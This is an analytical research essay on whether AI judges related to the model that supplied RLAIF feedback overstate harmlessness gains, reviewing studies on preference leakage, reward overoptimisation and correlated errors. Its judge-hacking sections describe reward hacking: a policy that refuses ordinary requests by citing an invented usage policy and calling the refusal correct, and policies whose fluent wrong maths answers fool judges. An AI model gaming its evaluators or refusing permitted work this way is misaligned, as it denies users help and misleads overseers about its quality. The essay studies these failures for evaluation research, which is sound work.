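Position bias is the clearest recurring mistake in Lee and colleagues' paper. They measured it on summaries, not on harmlessness, by showing each pair to the labeller in both orders. They tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 as labellers. The largest chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. But a policy can't exploit this bias, because the order of two responses doesn't depend on their content, and averaging over both orders removes most of the effect. An error can mislead training only if it depends on something the policy controls, such as wording, length or tone.

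Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested features of that kind. Besides apologies, they added citations and offers to help with something else, because both often appear in safe responses in training data. A model trained on such data can learn to treat these features as evidence of safety, as the result for apologies suggests.

Before relying on their feedback models, Bai and colleagues tested them in *Constitutional AI* on 438 pairs of responses, having chosen the better response in each pair themselves. About half the pairs came from an older set on which models already scored well over 90%. The researchers wrote the other 217 to be harder, mostly as subtle tests of harmlessness, and in some of them the worse response was an evasive one. The larger models were considerably more accurate when they reasoned in writing. The researchers concluded from the trend that models with more than 52 billion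 parameters would be competitive with preference models trained on human feedback, which implies that the models they had still fell slightly short.

The test covers helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness. The same team wrote both the test and the principles, so if the team had a blind spot, a feedback model that shared it would not have scored lower for it. A second test used 254 red-team conversations that the crowdworker and a reviewer had both placed at the same extreme of the scale. This selection leaves out the doubtful cases, where a recurring mistake is most likely.

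The evidence for the first premise is therefore good evidence that systematic errors exist. It gives much less information about how large those errors are on harmlessness, or which responses they favour.

### What training does with the errors

Lee and colleagues warn that AI labels can carry a model's biases into the training data, and that the trained policy may then amplify them. Bai and colleagues saw something like this when they trained their models for too long. Some models became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, and others added stock reassurance to most of their responses. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model clearly rejected the idea, then told the user it was "totally normal to wonder" and offered to listen.

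The principles probably encouraged excessive warmth. Five of the sixteen used in the comparisons favor polite, friendly or cordial responses. If two responses reject racism equally well, a feedback model applying one of these principles would tend to choose the warmer one. The preference model then learns to reward warmth, and training makes responses warmer than intended.

Bai and colleagues tried several remedies:

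- They reworded principles to discourage preachy or accusatory responses. Three of the sixteen contain such wording.
- They drew a principle at random for each comparison, which made the preference model's scores more robust than using one principle throughout.
- They kept the labels from being too confident. A feedback model that wrote out its reasoning usually committed almost completely to one answer, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without a limit, the policy learned more extreme responses.

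They assessed most of these remedies by reading responses, and did not measure how much overtraining reduced harmlessness. Their observation shows that training amplifies whatever the feedback favours, but not whether an AI judge would have given the overtrained models higher scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the general effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests they wanted, so they used a "gold" preference model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" models on most of those labels, then optimised a policy against a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

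The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results well:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the policy's responses have moved from where they started (it is the square root of the KL divergence). The constants α and β describe the early gain and the later decline. By this formula, the true gain peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, of the distance at which it falls back to zero. Larger proxies and more labels both helped. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point did little more than stopping training early would have done.

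Leaving out the preference model does not seem to solve the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons.

However, a policy trained with AI feedback can exploit two gaps, and Gao and colleagues measured only the first. The first is between the preference model and the feedback model it imperfectly imitates, which corresponds to the gap between proxy and gold. The second is between the feedback model's labels and what people consider harmful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. If the feedback model is also the judge, it can detect a policy that exploits the first gap, because its own labels wouldn't favor those responses, but not one that exploits the second.

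The experiment also used ordinary instructions, not red-team prompts. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues caution that similarities between such models might limit how well the results carry over to real human labels. If the gold model shared some of the proxies' errors, the gold score overstated the gain, for the same reason that a judge related to the feedback model would.

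### Whether the judge makes the same mistakes

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes the labelling and judging models in this kind of research as typically closely related, since developers tend to use off-the-shelf models or earlier versions of the same model as judges. It is less certain that related models make the same mistakes.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to expect shared errors. The researchers gave 13 AI judges requests that professional annotators had labelled, and varied the written definition of safety that came with the instructions.

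Removing the definition changed the judges' accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. The researchers then tried two altered definitions. One classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. To comply, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on a set of prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but they changed about 5%.

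Most of the judges could understand the instructions, since they correctly applied an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. They changed their verdicts more than twice as often when the researchers kept the altered definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2". Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges rely on a boundary between safe and unsafe that they learned in training, and give the written definition little weight.

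The safety policies of leading developers reportedly have much in common. If so, models from different companies may have learned similar boundaries, and a judge from another company would be less independent than it looks. Even if a developer gives the judge and the feedback model different principles, their verdicts may be much the same.

Other results count against the third premise. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six widely used models on about 350 prompts and found them less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced or regulated harms. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, only one of them is wrong, so they don't make all the same errors.

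Models from the same family can err in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues' three labellers belong to one model family. When a labeller chose the same position twice, the largest favoured the first response 94% of the time, while the middle and smallest favoured the second 91% and 99% of the time. Position bias may be unusual in this respect, but it shows that belonging to the same family is only a reason to suspect shared errors.

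### A worked model of the overstatement

A simple calculation shows how much shared errors could matter. Suppose each response has a true harmlessness, and that the training reward and the judge's score each add an error to it:

reward = harmlessness + feedback error

judge's score = harmlessness + judge's error

In an invented example, harmlessness has a variance of 1 across responses, and the errors of the AI feedback and the judge each have a variance of 0.5. The correlation between the two errors is 0.8, so their covariance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

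Training favours responses with a higher reward. For example, choosing the highest-scoring of three responses raises the reward by about one unit on average. Part of that unit is real harmlessness and part is error, in proportion to their variances:

true gain = 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

Gao and colleagues prove this formula in their paper. The same reasoning gives the judge's score, which picks up the true gain and the shared part of the error:

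judged gain = (1 + 0.4) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.93

The judge overstates the gain by 0.93 / 0.67 − 1, or 40%. Other correlations give these results:

| Correlation of the errors | True gain | Judged gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the judge's error equals the feedback error) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 15% |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | −10% |

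If a judge's errors are uncorrelated with the errors that training rewarded, they cancel out in the average, even though the judge is just as inaccurate on any single response as one that shares those errors.

Checking the two judges' accuracy on the untrained policy's responses would not reveal the difference between them. In this model, a judge picks the truly more harmless of two randomly chosen responses about 80% of the time, however strongly its errors correlate with the feedback model's. But the judge with a correlation of 0.8 would agree with the feedback model's choices on 88% of pairs, and the judge with uncorrelated errors on 73%. A judge is therefore suspect if it agrees with the feedback model much more often than its accuracy would predict.

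The calculation makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that harmlessness and both errors are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and any relationship between them is linear. The second is that the errors are independent of harmlessness.

If the relations are linear, more reward always brings more true harmlessness. Gao and colleagues note that their own results contradict this, since the gold score eventually fell. They think the main cause is that optimisation produces responses unlike any in the preference model's training data. A judge that was wrong about the same responses could score the policy as improving while it was getting worse. The 40% could then be far too low.

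The judge's errors are not independent of the errors in the AI feedback, because both sets of judgments are usually right on flat refusals and often wrong on borderline responses. If a policy learned to refuse outright, both would contain few errors, and the harmlessness improvement would be less overstated. Constitutional AI aims instead for engaged, explained responses, which are harder to judge.

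### Five effects that are easy to confuse

Several different problems go by names such as "judge bias" or "circular evaluation". They need different evidence:

| Effect | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | A judge scores text it wrote itself too highly | Mix its responses with equally good ones from other models |
| Preference leakage | A judge scores a model too highly because the model learned from the judge's relative | Train copies of one policy on feedback from different families, then score each copy with judges from every family |
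| Correlated errors | Two judges mislabel the same responses more often than chance would explain | Compare both with human labels on those responses |
| Exploitation | Training finds responses that the reward overrates | Compare the reward with human ratings as training continues |
| A common constitution | The feedback model and the judge apply the same written principles | Ask people to apply those principles |

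The argument about shared errors assumes both that training exploits errors in the reward and that the judge makes similar errors. If training exploits the reward but the judge's errors are unrelated, the judge's scores will show that the model improved less than the reward suggests. If the errors match but training hasn't exploited them, the judge will be wrong about the models before and after training to a similar extent, and much of the mistake will cancel out. Both conditions together would produce preference leakage when the judge is related to the feedback model, but so could other causes, such as a preference for a familiar style.

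The argument does not depend on self-preference, which can even bias a judge against the trained policy. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments on helpfulness, the policy started as an exact copy of the model that gave the feedback. If that model also served as the judge and favoured its own text, it would favour the policy as it was before training and so understate the gain.

Ulurmak and Kurban likewise argue that a symptom of failed measurement, such as a score that rises without a matching improvement, does not identify the mechanism behind it. A judge's preference for its own writing is therefore weak evidence that it overstates the improvement from its feedback.

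### When the judge applies the same constitution

A developer could object that the feedback model and the judge are meant to agree. If the constitution defines good behaviour, a judge that applied other principles would measure the wrong thing.

If a developer claims only that the policy follows the constitution better than it did before training, the judge should use that constitution. But if the developer claims that the policy is more harmless, the constitution is only one attempt to describe harmlessness, and its flaws count as errors. Bai and colleagues say that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research and that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them, so it would be strange to treat their list as the definition of harm.

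One of the paper's worked examples shows how a principle can go wrong. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. After three rounds of revision, the response condemns theft as illegal and points the user to assistance programs. One of the principles for this stage is to check for anything inappropriate for young children, and the fourth critique is that such frank talk of illegality may be too intense for them. Nothing in the request suggests that the user is a child, yet the final response no longer mentions the law. A judge applying the same principle might well score this version higher. The judge would be following the constitution correctly, but the score would not show whether the response had become less harmful.

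The feedback model and the judge can also share an error by misapplying a sound constitution. Suppose the constitution forbids help with theft, but both models fail to flag such help when it is written as a story. This is a shared error under either claim, because people applying the same text would reach a different verdict.

When the judge and the feedback model share a constitution, that constitution is the intended standard for claims about following it, but it limits what the score can establish about broader claims. It biases the score only where the models' reading departs from the text. Asking people to apply the constitution to a sample of responses would help distinguish a shared misreading from correct use of the text. The results from Alloula and colleagues make this check more important, because a judge that barely responds to a written definition may agree with the feedback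 model for reasons that have little to do with the constitution.

### Objections

Human raters share biases too. People like courteous responses, and a policy trained on human feedback can exploit that preference, just as one trained on AI feedback can exploit a model's biases. The argument therefore applies to any evaluation whose raters resemble the source of the training feedback, and the size of the overstatement depends on how strongly their errors correlate. Human errors presumably correlate less with a feedback model's errors than a related model's do, but still correlate somewhat, because models learn from human writing and ratings. At a correlation of 0.3, the worked model still gives an overstatement of 15%.

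Shared errors affect comparisons between AI and human feedback. Human raters probably share more errors with human labels than with AI labels, so they should, if anything, favour the policy trained on human feedback. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, human raters scored the AI-feedback policy 12 points higher on harmlessness, and shared error is unlikely to explain that gap. An AI judge would have leaned towards the AI-feedback policy, so the same gap would have been much weaker evidence if the judge had been a model related to the labeller.

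A related judge could also be harsher than an unrelated one. General harshness doesn't stop the judge from overstating the gain, because it lowers scores both before and after training. Harshness helps only when it targets the features that training rewarded. For example, a judge instructed to penalise stock reassurance might have errors that correlate negatively with the feedback model's, and it would then understate the gain. Anyone who suspects that a related judge has overstated the gain in a particular case therefore has to check the direction of the error.

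A more accurate judge overstates the improvement less. In the worked model, halving the typical size of the judge's error cuts the overstatement from 40% to 20%, and halving the feedback model's error as well cuts it to 10%. Larger models tend to be better labellers. On summaries, Lee and colleagues' smallest labeller agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs and their largest on 78.0%.

But these figures hold the correlation at 0.8, and it might rise as models improve, if the remaining mistakes are on cases that are hard for all models. Better average accuracy also doesn't guarantee a better result after training. Lee and colleagues trained two preference models for summaries on labels from differently worded instructions. The one that agreed with people more often, at 77.9% against 74.2%, produced the worse policy. Alloula and colleagues' judges included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the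 tendency to stick to learned boundaries is not confined to old or weak models.

Finally, people judged the main result of *Constitutional AI* and supplied Lee and colleagues' harmless rates, so an AI judge's errors can't have inflated either result directly. Lee and colleagues did use an off-the-shelf model to help choose which saved version of each policy to evaluate, along with the rewards and a reading of about a dozen examples. That may have led them to pick a version that AI models overrate, but any such mistake would have lowered the score from human raters.

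A milder version of the argument applies to the Constitutional AI result, because the instruction about evasive responses gave the crowdworkers part of the standard that the feedback model used. The full argument applies to evaluations that use an AI model as the judge instead of crowdworkers.

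## Experiments on judges related to the training signal

If related judges share the errors of the AI feedback, they should score a trained model higher than unrelated judges do. Researchers have measured that difference mostly for general answer quality, in models trained to copy another model's responses. The evidence on harmlessness is less direct.

### Measuring a judge's favour towards its own students

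Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B both as sources of training data and as judges:

1. Each of the three models wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts.
2. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model, the student, on each set of responses. They did this with two students, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Both had only been pretrained, so neither had already picked up another model's habits from instruction training.
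3. The judges compared the students' answers in pairs on two public tests of general answer quality, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

In each pair, the two related judges serve as controls for each other. These are the AlpacaEval results for two Mistral students, one trained on GPT-4o's responses and the other on Gemini's:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
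|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The leakage score measures how far each student's win rate under the judge related to it exceeds its average under both judges, as a percentage of that average. GPT-4o's student wins 55.1% under its related judge, which is 19.9% above its average of 45.95%. Gemini's student wins 63.2%, which is 16.9% above its average of 54.05%. The leakage score is the mean of these two increases, 18.4%. When there are no ties and neither student is far ahead, the score is about the same as the difference in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which here is 18.3.

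The leakage score measures only the extra favour that a judge gives to its own student. A real difference in quality between the students cancels out, because it raises the better student's win rate with both judges. Unfortunately, any bias the judges share also cancels out. If GPT-4o and Gemini overrated neat formatting equally, this would not affect the score, however much they overrated it.

It also doesn't show which judge is biased. If people gave GPT-4o's student a 46% win rate, both judges would be overrating their own students by about nine points. If people gave it 55%, the whole discrepancy would come from Gemini. Li and colleagues had three annotators compare responses to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and concluded that Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama favoured its own least. That order is tentative, because a win rate from 100 questions has a margin of error of about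 ten points.

### Large scores for some pairs, none for others

The main results range from −1.5% to 37.1%:

| Data sources and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

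All the large scores involve Gemini. A significance test on Arena-Hard confirmed leakage for both pairs that included Gemini, with either student, but not for the GPT-4o and Llama pair. When the researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its scores were between 7.1% and 18.5% in pairs with GPT-4o or Gemini, and close to zero with Llama.

The result for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that the two judges have similar preferences and each favours both students about equally. If the second explanation is right, a developer can't assume that a judge is independent because it comes from another company.

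Individual scores are also less precise than they look, because rewording the judges' instructions raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini with the Mistral students from 28.7% to 38.7%.

### Degrees of relatedness

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data. The scores are averages over the two tests:

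| Relationship between data source and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The source learned from the judge, then wrote responses to new prompts | 22.3% |
| The source learned from the judge, then wrote responses to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

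In the second and third rows, a first student was trained on the judge's responses and then wrote the responses used to train a second student. Almost all the leakage remained, even though the second student was never trained on anything the judge had written. A developer therefore can't establish that a judge is independent just by confirming that it did not supply the training data, because the model that did supply the data may have learned from the judge.

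Being from the same model family matters much less, at least between distant versions. However, the older judges were also weaker, and a judge that makes many random mistakes doesn't consistently favour any model. Part of the drop to 2.8% may therefore be due to noisier verdicts rather than greater independence.

### The result closest to AI feedback

Most of these students copied whole responses, whereas a policy trained with RLAIF writes its own responses and learns from another model's judgements of them. In one experiment closer to RLAIF, the researchers first trained Mistral on human-written answers and had it write two responses to each prompt. GPT-4o or Gemini picked the better one, and the researchers trained Mistral on these choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate preference model.

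The leakage score was 5.2% after DPO and 23.6% after copying. It was −2.7% when the researchers gave the model four of the source's responses as examples instead of training it. The score after DPO may be low because the source can only favour one of the policy's responses over another, so its own phrasing never enters the training data.

The 5.2% averages 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. If the two judges disagree on a quarter of AlpacaEval's 805 questions, a gap of 2.7 points is about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The Arena-Hard score is more likely to be real, since the significance test detected leakage for another pair that scored 7.4%.

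RLAIF could produce more than 5%. DPO here used a fixed set of comparisons, but in reinforcement learning the policy keeps writing new responses and being rewarded for them, which gives it more opportunities to find whatever the feedback overrates. The leakage score also leaves out errors that both judges share.

Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. It was also higher when judges based their verdicts on subjective qualities such as fairness. Judgements of harm are often subjective too, which is another reason for caution, but Li and colleagues did not test red-team prompts.

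### What the judge responds to

The judges did not seem able to identify responses from their own students. When asked whether a response came from a model trained on their output, they were right 41% to 53% of the time. A small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written a response was right 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The students had learned recognisable patterns, and the judges preferred those patterns even though they could not identify them.

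To find out which habits affected the leakage score, the researchers had another model rewrite the responses while keeping their content. With GPT-4o and a newer Gemini model as judges, removing distinctive style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing distinctive formatting cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording cut it to 11.2%. The effect was smaller for Llama and Gemini, where removing style lowered the score from 18.8% to 14.6%.

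Safety training also creates habits, including apologies and warnings that can sway judges of harm, so the same kind of leakage could affect harmlessness scores.

Evidence from public leaderboards is weaker. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as the judge, while LMArena uses human votes. AlpacaEval ranked three models trained on output from OpenAI's GPT models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did. With only three models, a difference of that size could have many causes.

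### A policy that fooled the stronger judge too

Preference leakage can occur without deliberate optimisation against the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise a judge's score.

The researchers used the same kind of design as the earlier work on overoptimisation, treating a stronger model's scores as ground truth. The stronger judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges, based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, to reproduce those scores. They then trained policies using the smaller judges' scores as rewards. Both the training judge and the stronger judge scored the resulting policies on 1,000 new prompts.

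Some of the smaller judges gave a score straight away. The policies trained against these judges mostly reached the maximum reward of 9, but the scores the stronger judge gave them eventually fell. A larger training judge delayed this drop but didn't prevent it.

Other judges learned to write out their reasoning by imitating the stronger judge's. In training with these judges, the stronger judge's scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. A researcher who saw these scores but read no responses would have concluded that training had succeeded.

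Liu and colleagues found that a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests. One user had asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, citing a usage policy it had made up, and added text saying that the refusal was correct. They inspected more than 100 responses, and all followed this pattern.

The pattern also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing questions in a newer version of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 gave the policy a score of 89.6% against a baseline model, higher than it gave Gemini 2.5. On the harder general questions, the policy scored 39.1%. A second policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses, used similar manipulation and scored 90.8% on the creative writing questions and 86.2% on the harder general ones.

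### Why false refusals are a problem for harmlessness tests

These experiments used general instructions, but an explained refusal is close to what harmlessness training is supposed to produce in response to a dangerous request. Suppose a developer evaluates such a policy with AI judges:

- On harmful requests, the attack success rate is near zero. This is accurate, but says nothing about whether the policy can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
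- In comparisons where the judge penalises evasive responses, the policy may still win, because it gives a reason for refusing.
- On harmless requests, a judge that has to decide whether each refusal was justified may accept the invented policy as a justification.
- On a general test of quality, the policy may score well, as it did with GPT-4.1.

Measuring both helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't reveal such a policy if the same pattern inflates the judges' scores on both. A person who read a few of the responses would notice the problem almost immediately.

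The experiment is limited as evidence about relatedness. gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so it doesn't show that a judge from another company would have been fooled. The policies based on two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard. People also didn't rate the responses systematically, although the failure was obvious in this case.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without letting them copy the stronger judge's reasoning. Comparing these with the other judges gives some of the best evidence on relatedness in the paper. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100 (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance):

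| Training judge | Agreement with the stronger judge | The stronger judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with written rubrics | 89.7 | Similar pattern |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned independently | 85.1 | Similar pattern |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the stronger judge | 85.9 | Rose to a very high level |

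The last two judges were the same size and agreed with the stronger judge almost equally often on a fixed set of responses. But only the judge that had copied the stronger judge's reasoning led to a policy that the stronger judge also overrated. This is consistent with a model picking up some of a judge's blind spots when it imitates that judge's reasoning.

Copying could also have improved the smaller judge in ways that the agreement figure doesn't measure. Longer reasoning seemed to help on its own. But the Llama policy's high scores did not come from better responses, so the improvement was not in what people would want.

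The comparison also shows why testing a judge before training is not enough. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the stronger judge more often than the last judge in the table did, and the agreement figures would not have predicted either failure. The responses that exposed the judges' errors appeared only during training.

### How far exploits carry over to another family

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured the transfer of exploited errors on grade-school mathematics, where the correct answers are known. The policies were two small Qwen2.5 models. The judges saw each problem and proposed solution without the correct answer, and the reward was based on their confidence that the solution was right.

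Training made the judges accept more of the policies' answers without making the policies noticeably better. For example, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers before training and 91% after, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Many of the accepted solutions were fluent but wrong. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

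Wang measured how thoroughly a judge had been fooled with the formula

fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and F is the share it accepts later. A judge that went from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60% would have a fooled fraction of 0.5.

To test for transfer, Wang gave a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge gave fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18, so Llama accepted them about as often as ordinary wrong answers, or less often. Answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges gave values from 0.07 to 0.36. The scoring program misread some correct answers in the largest judge's set as wrong, which probably inflates the values for that set.

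Llama accepted 45% to 54% of the policies' wrong answers even before training, so a fooled fraction near zero means that it still accepted about half of them. Only part of the extra advantage that training had given these answers with the Qwen judges carried over to Llama. More of it carried over from the better judges, which suggests that a strong judge's remaining mistakes may be ones that other models also make, though this is a guess from one Llama judge and a handful of training runs. According to Wang, earlier work by Zhou on the same mathematics problems found that such errors did transfer between model families.

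The study also shows that a related judge isn't always the easiest to fool. With the smaller Qwen policy, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo 2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI. The Qwen judge was fooled least even though it was related to the policy, probably because it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Choosing a judge therefore requires considering its ability as well as its relation to the policy.

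The models were small, the subject was mathematics, and each combination had only two to four runs. Wang directed the study and checked the numbers, but Claude Opus 5.5 did the computations and wrote the text.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are by how much their mistakes overlap, after allowing for the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. They found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. This broadens what counts as a related judge, because two models can be similar without either having learned from the other. The study also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

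Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Sharing a developer or architecture made errors more similar, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

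Models that agree on the wrong answer to an exam question may not also agree that a harmful response is safe. Still, both studies are evidence against assuming that a judge is independent because a different company made it, and they suggest that the problem could grow as models improve.

### AI-judged gains that held up

Other experiments used a different judge for evaluation from the one that supplied the rewards, and some of their gains passed a further check.

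Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained four policies with rewards that combined scores from a Qwen model with checks by small programs. The Qwen model scored responses for overall quality and against a rubric that GPT-5 wrote for each prompt, while the programs checked requirements such as word counts. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, one policy's creative writing score rose from 59.4 to 79.8. GPT-4.1 is related to GPT-5, so some of this gain could be leakage.

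In a blinded check, three people preferred the trained model's response in 50.7% of comparisons and the other response in 8.7%. This supports the direction of the gain but doesn't confirm its size, because a share of wins can't be converted into points on GPT-4.1's scale. The three were not experts, and Weng and colleagues describe the check as small and supplementary to their main tests. All four policies also gained 2 to 12 points on a test that uses programs instead of an AI judge to check whether responses follow instructions.

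*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a Qwen model to write the rubrics and judge the responses during training. Afterwards, Claude Sonnet 4 scored the policy 5.9 points higher on a test of moral reasoning and 8.9 points higher on one of legal reasoning. Sonnet 4 had some connection to the training, because an earlier Claude model was one of four whose answers helped shape the training questions. But the policy also gained 4.3 points on a reasoning test marked by exact answers, so no judge could have inflated that score. Each result comes from a single run.

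These experiments show that an AI-judged gain can be real even when the judge has some connection to the training signal. This is consistent with the argument about shared errors, which predicts only that a related judge will overstate the gain.

### The closest evidence on harm

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 models in simulated conversations about personal problems, risky choices and politics. A Llama model supplied the reward by estimating how satisfied each user would be. Some of the simulated users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking up smoking to lose weight, so a model being trained could earn a high reward by encouraging them.

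To avoid a circular evaluation, the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a model from another family, to score how far each response encouraged the harm or, in the political conversations, flattered the user's views. The three researchers then rated 150 responses themselves without seeing the judge's scores. They compared each person's ratings with the average of the other two, and did the same for the judge. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 for the judge and 0.807 for the people. The rank correlations were also similar, at 0.831 for the judge and 0.822 for the people.

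An unrelated judge can therefore come close to human agreement on harm, even for responses from policies trained with an AI model's rewards. The judge that Eshuijs and colleagues used was slightly too lenient. It rated responses about personal problems and risky choices as less harmful than the human raters did, so they rely on it to measure changes in harm, not absolute levels.

Even that use assumes that the judge did not become more lenient towards the policies as training went on. The agreement figures might not show such a change, because they pool all 150 responses, which came from different models and stages of training.

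The reward would have been a poor measure of harm. In the conversations about personal problems, the three largest models of one family ended with similar rewards but different levels of harmful encouragement. This is partly because the researchers asked the Llama judge about satisfaction. A related judge instructed to look for harm might have done better, but they did not test one.

### An experiment that would settle more

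None of these studies collected harmlessness scores for the same RLAIF-trained policy from a related judge, an unrelated judge and people. Eshuijs and colleagues used an unrelated judge and human ratings, but their reward was for satisfaction and they had no related harm judge. Li and colleagues used related judges and some human ratings, but they tested general quality.

One could test this directly by training a policy with harmlessness feedback from model A, then having judges and people score the same red-team responses from before and after training. Suppose the harmful share of responses falls by 30 points according to a judge related to A, 24 according to an unrelated judge, and 18 according to people. If the two judges are otherwise equally accurate, relatedness adds 6 points to the measured gain. Errors common to both judges add another 6, which can be found only by comparing with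 the human ratings. A leakage score would capture only the 6 points due to relatedness.

Training a second copy of the policy on feedback from model B would help separate the effect of a judge's relatedness from that of its ability. If judge A were just more lenient than judge B, it would overstate the gain for both copies. If relatedness were the cause, each judge would favour the copy trained on its own feedback.

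### Changing the judge or adding more judges

The simplest remedy is to choose a judge from another family, which probably helps. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, leakage fell sharply as the models became less closely related, and the answers that had fooled Wang's Qwen judges had at most a moderate advantage over ordinary wrong answers with the Llama judge. But using another family doesn't remove errors that are common across families. The developer also has to know what the judge and the feedback model were trained on, which many companies don't disclose.

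Using a panel of judges makes verdicts steadier, but averaging doesn't cancel errors that the judges share. In the worked model of shared errors, a judge overstates the gain by 40% if its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the feedback model's, and by 15% if the correlation is 0.3. Averaging the judges' scores also averages their overstatements, so a panel of one related judge (0.8) and two unrelated ones (0.3) would overstate the gain by (40 + 15 + 15) / 3, or about 23%. That is lower than the related judge's 40%, but leaving that judge out would reduce it to 15%.

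Panels of judges work better for comparing two trained models when each model is related to a judge on the panel, because the judges' biases toward their related models then partly cancel out. The biases don't cancel out this way when a trained model is compared with its untrained starting point.

### Changing the instructions, the text or the score

Li and colleagues tested several remedies on comparisons that people had already labelled. GPT-4 was the judge, and one response in each comparison came from a model related to it. They measured "error bias", the difference between two error rates. If GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's response in 30% of the comparisons that the other response should have won, and wrongly rejected it in 12% of those it should have won, the error bias would be 18 percentage points.

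| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge not to favour its own kind of response | 18.3 |
| Having the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text | 18.7 |
| Applying one overall correction to the judge's preferences | 20.7 |
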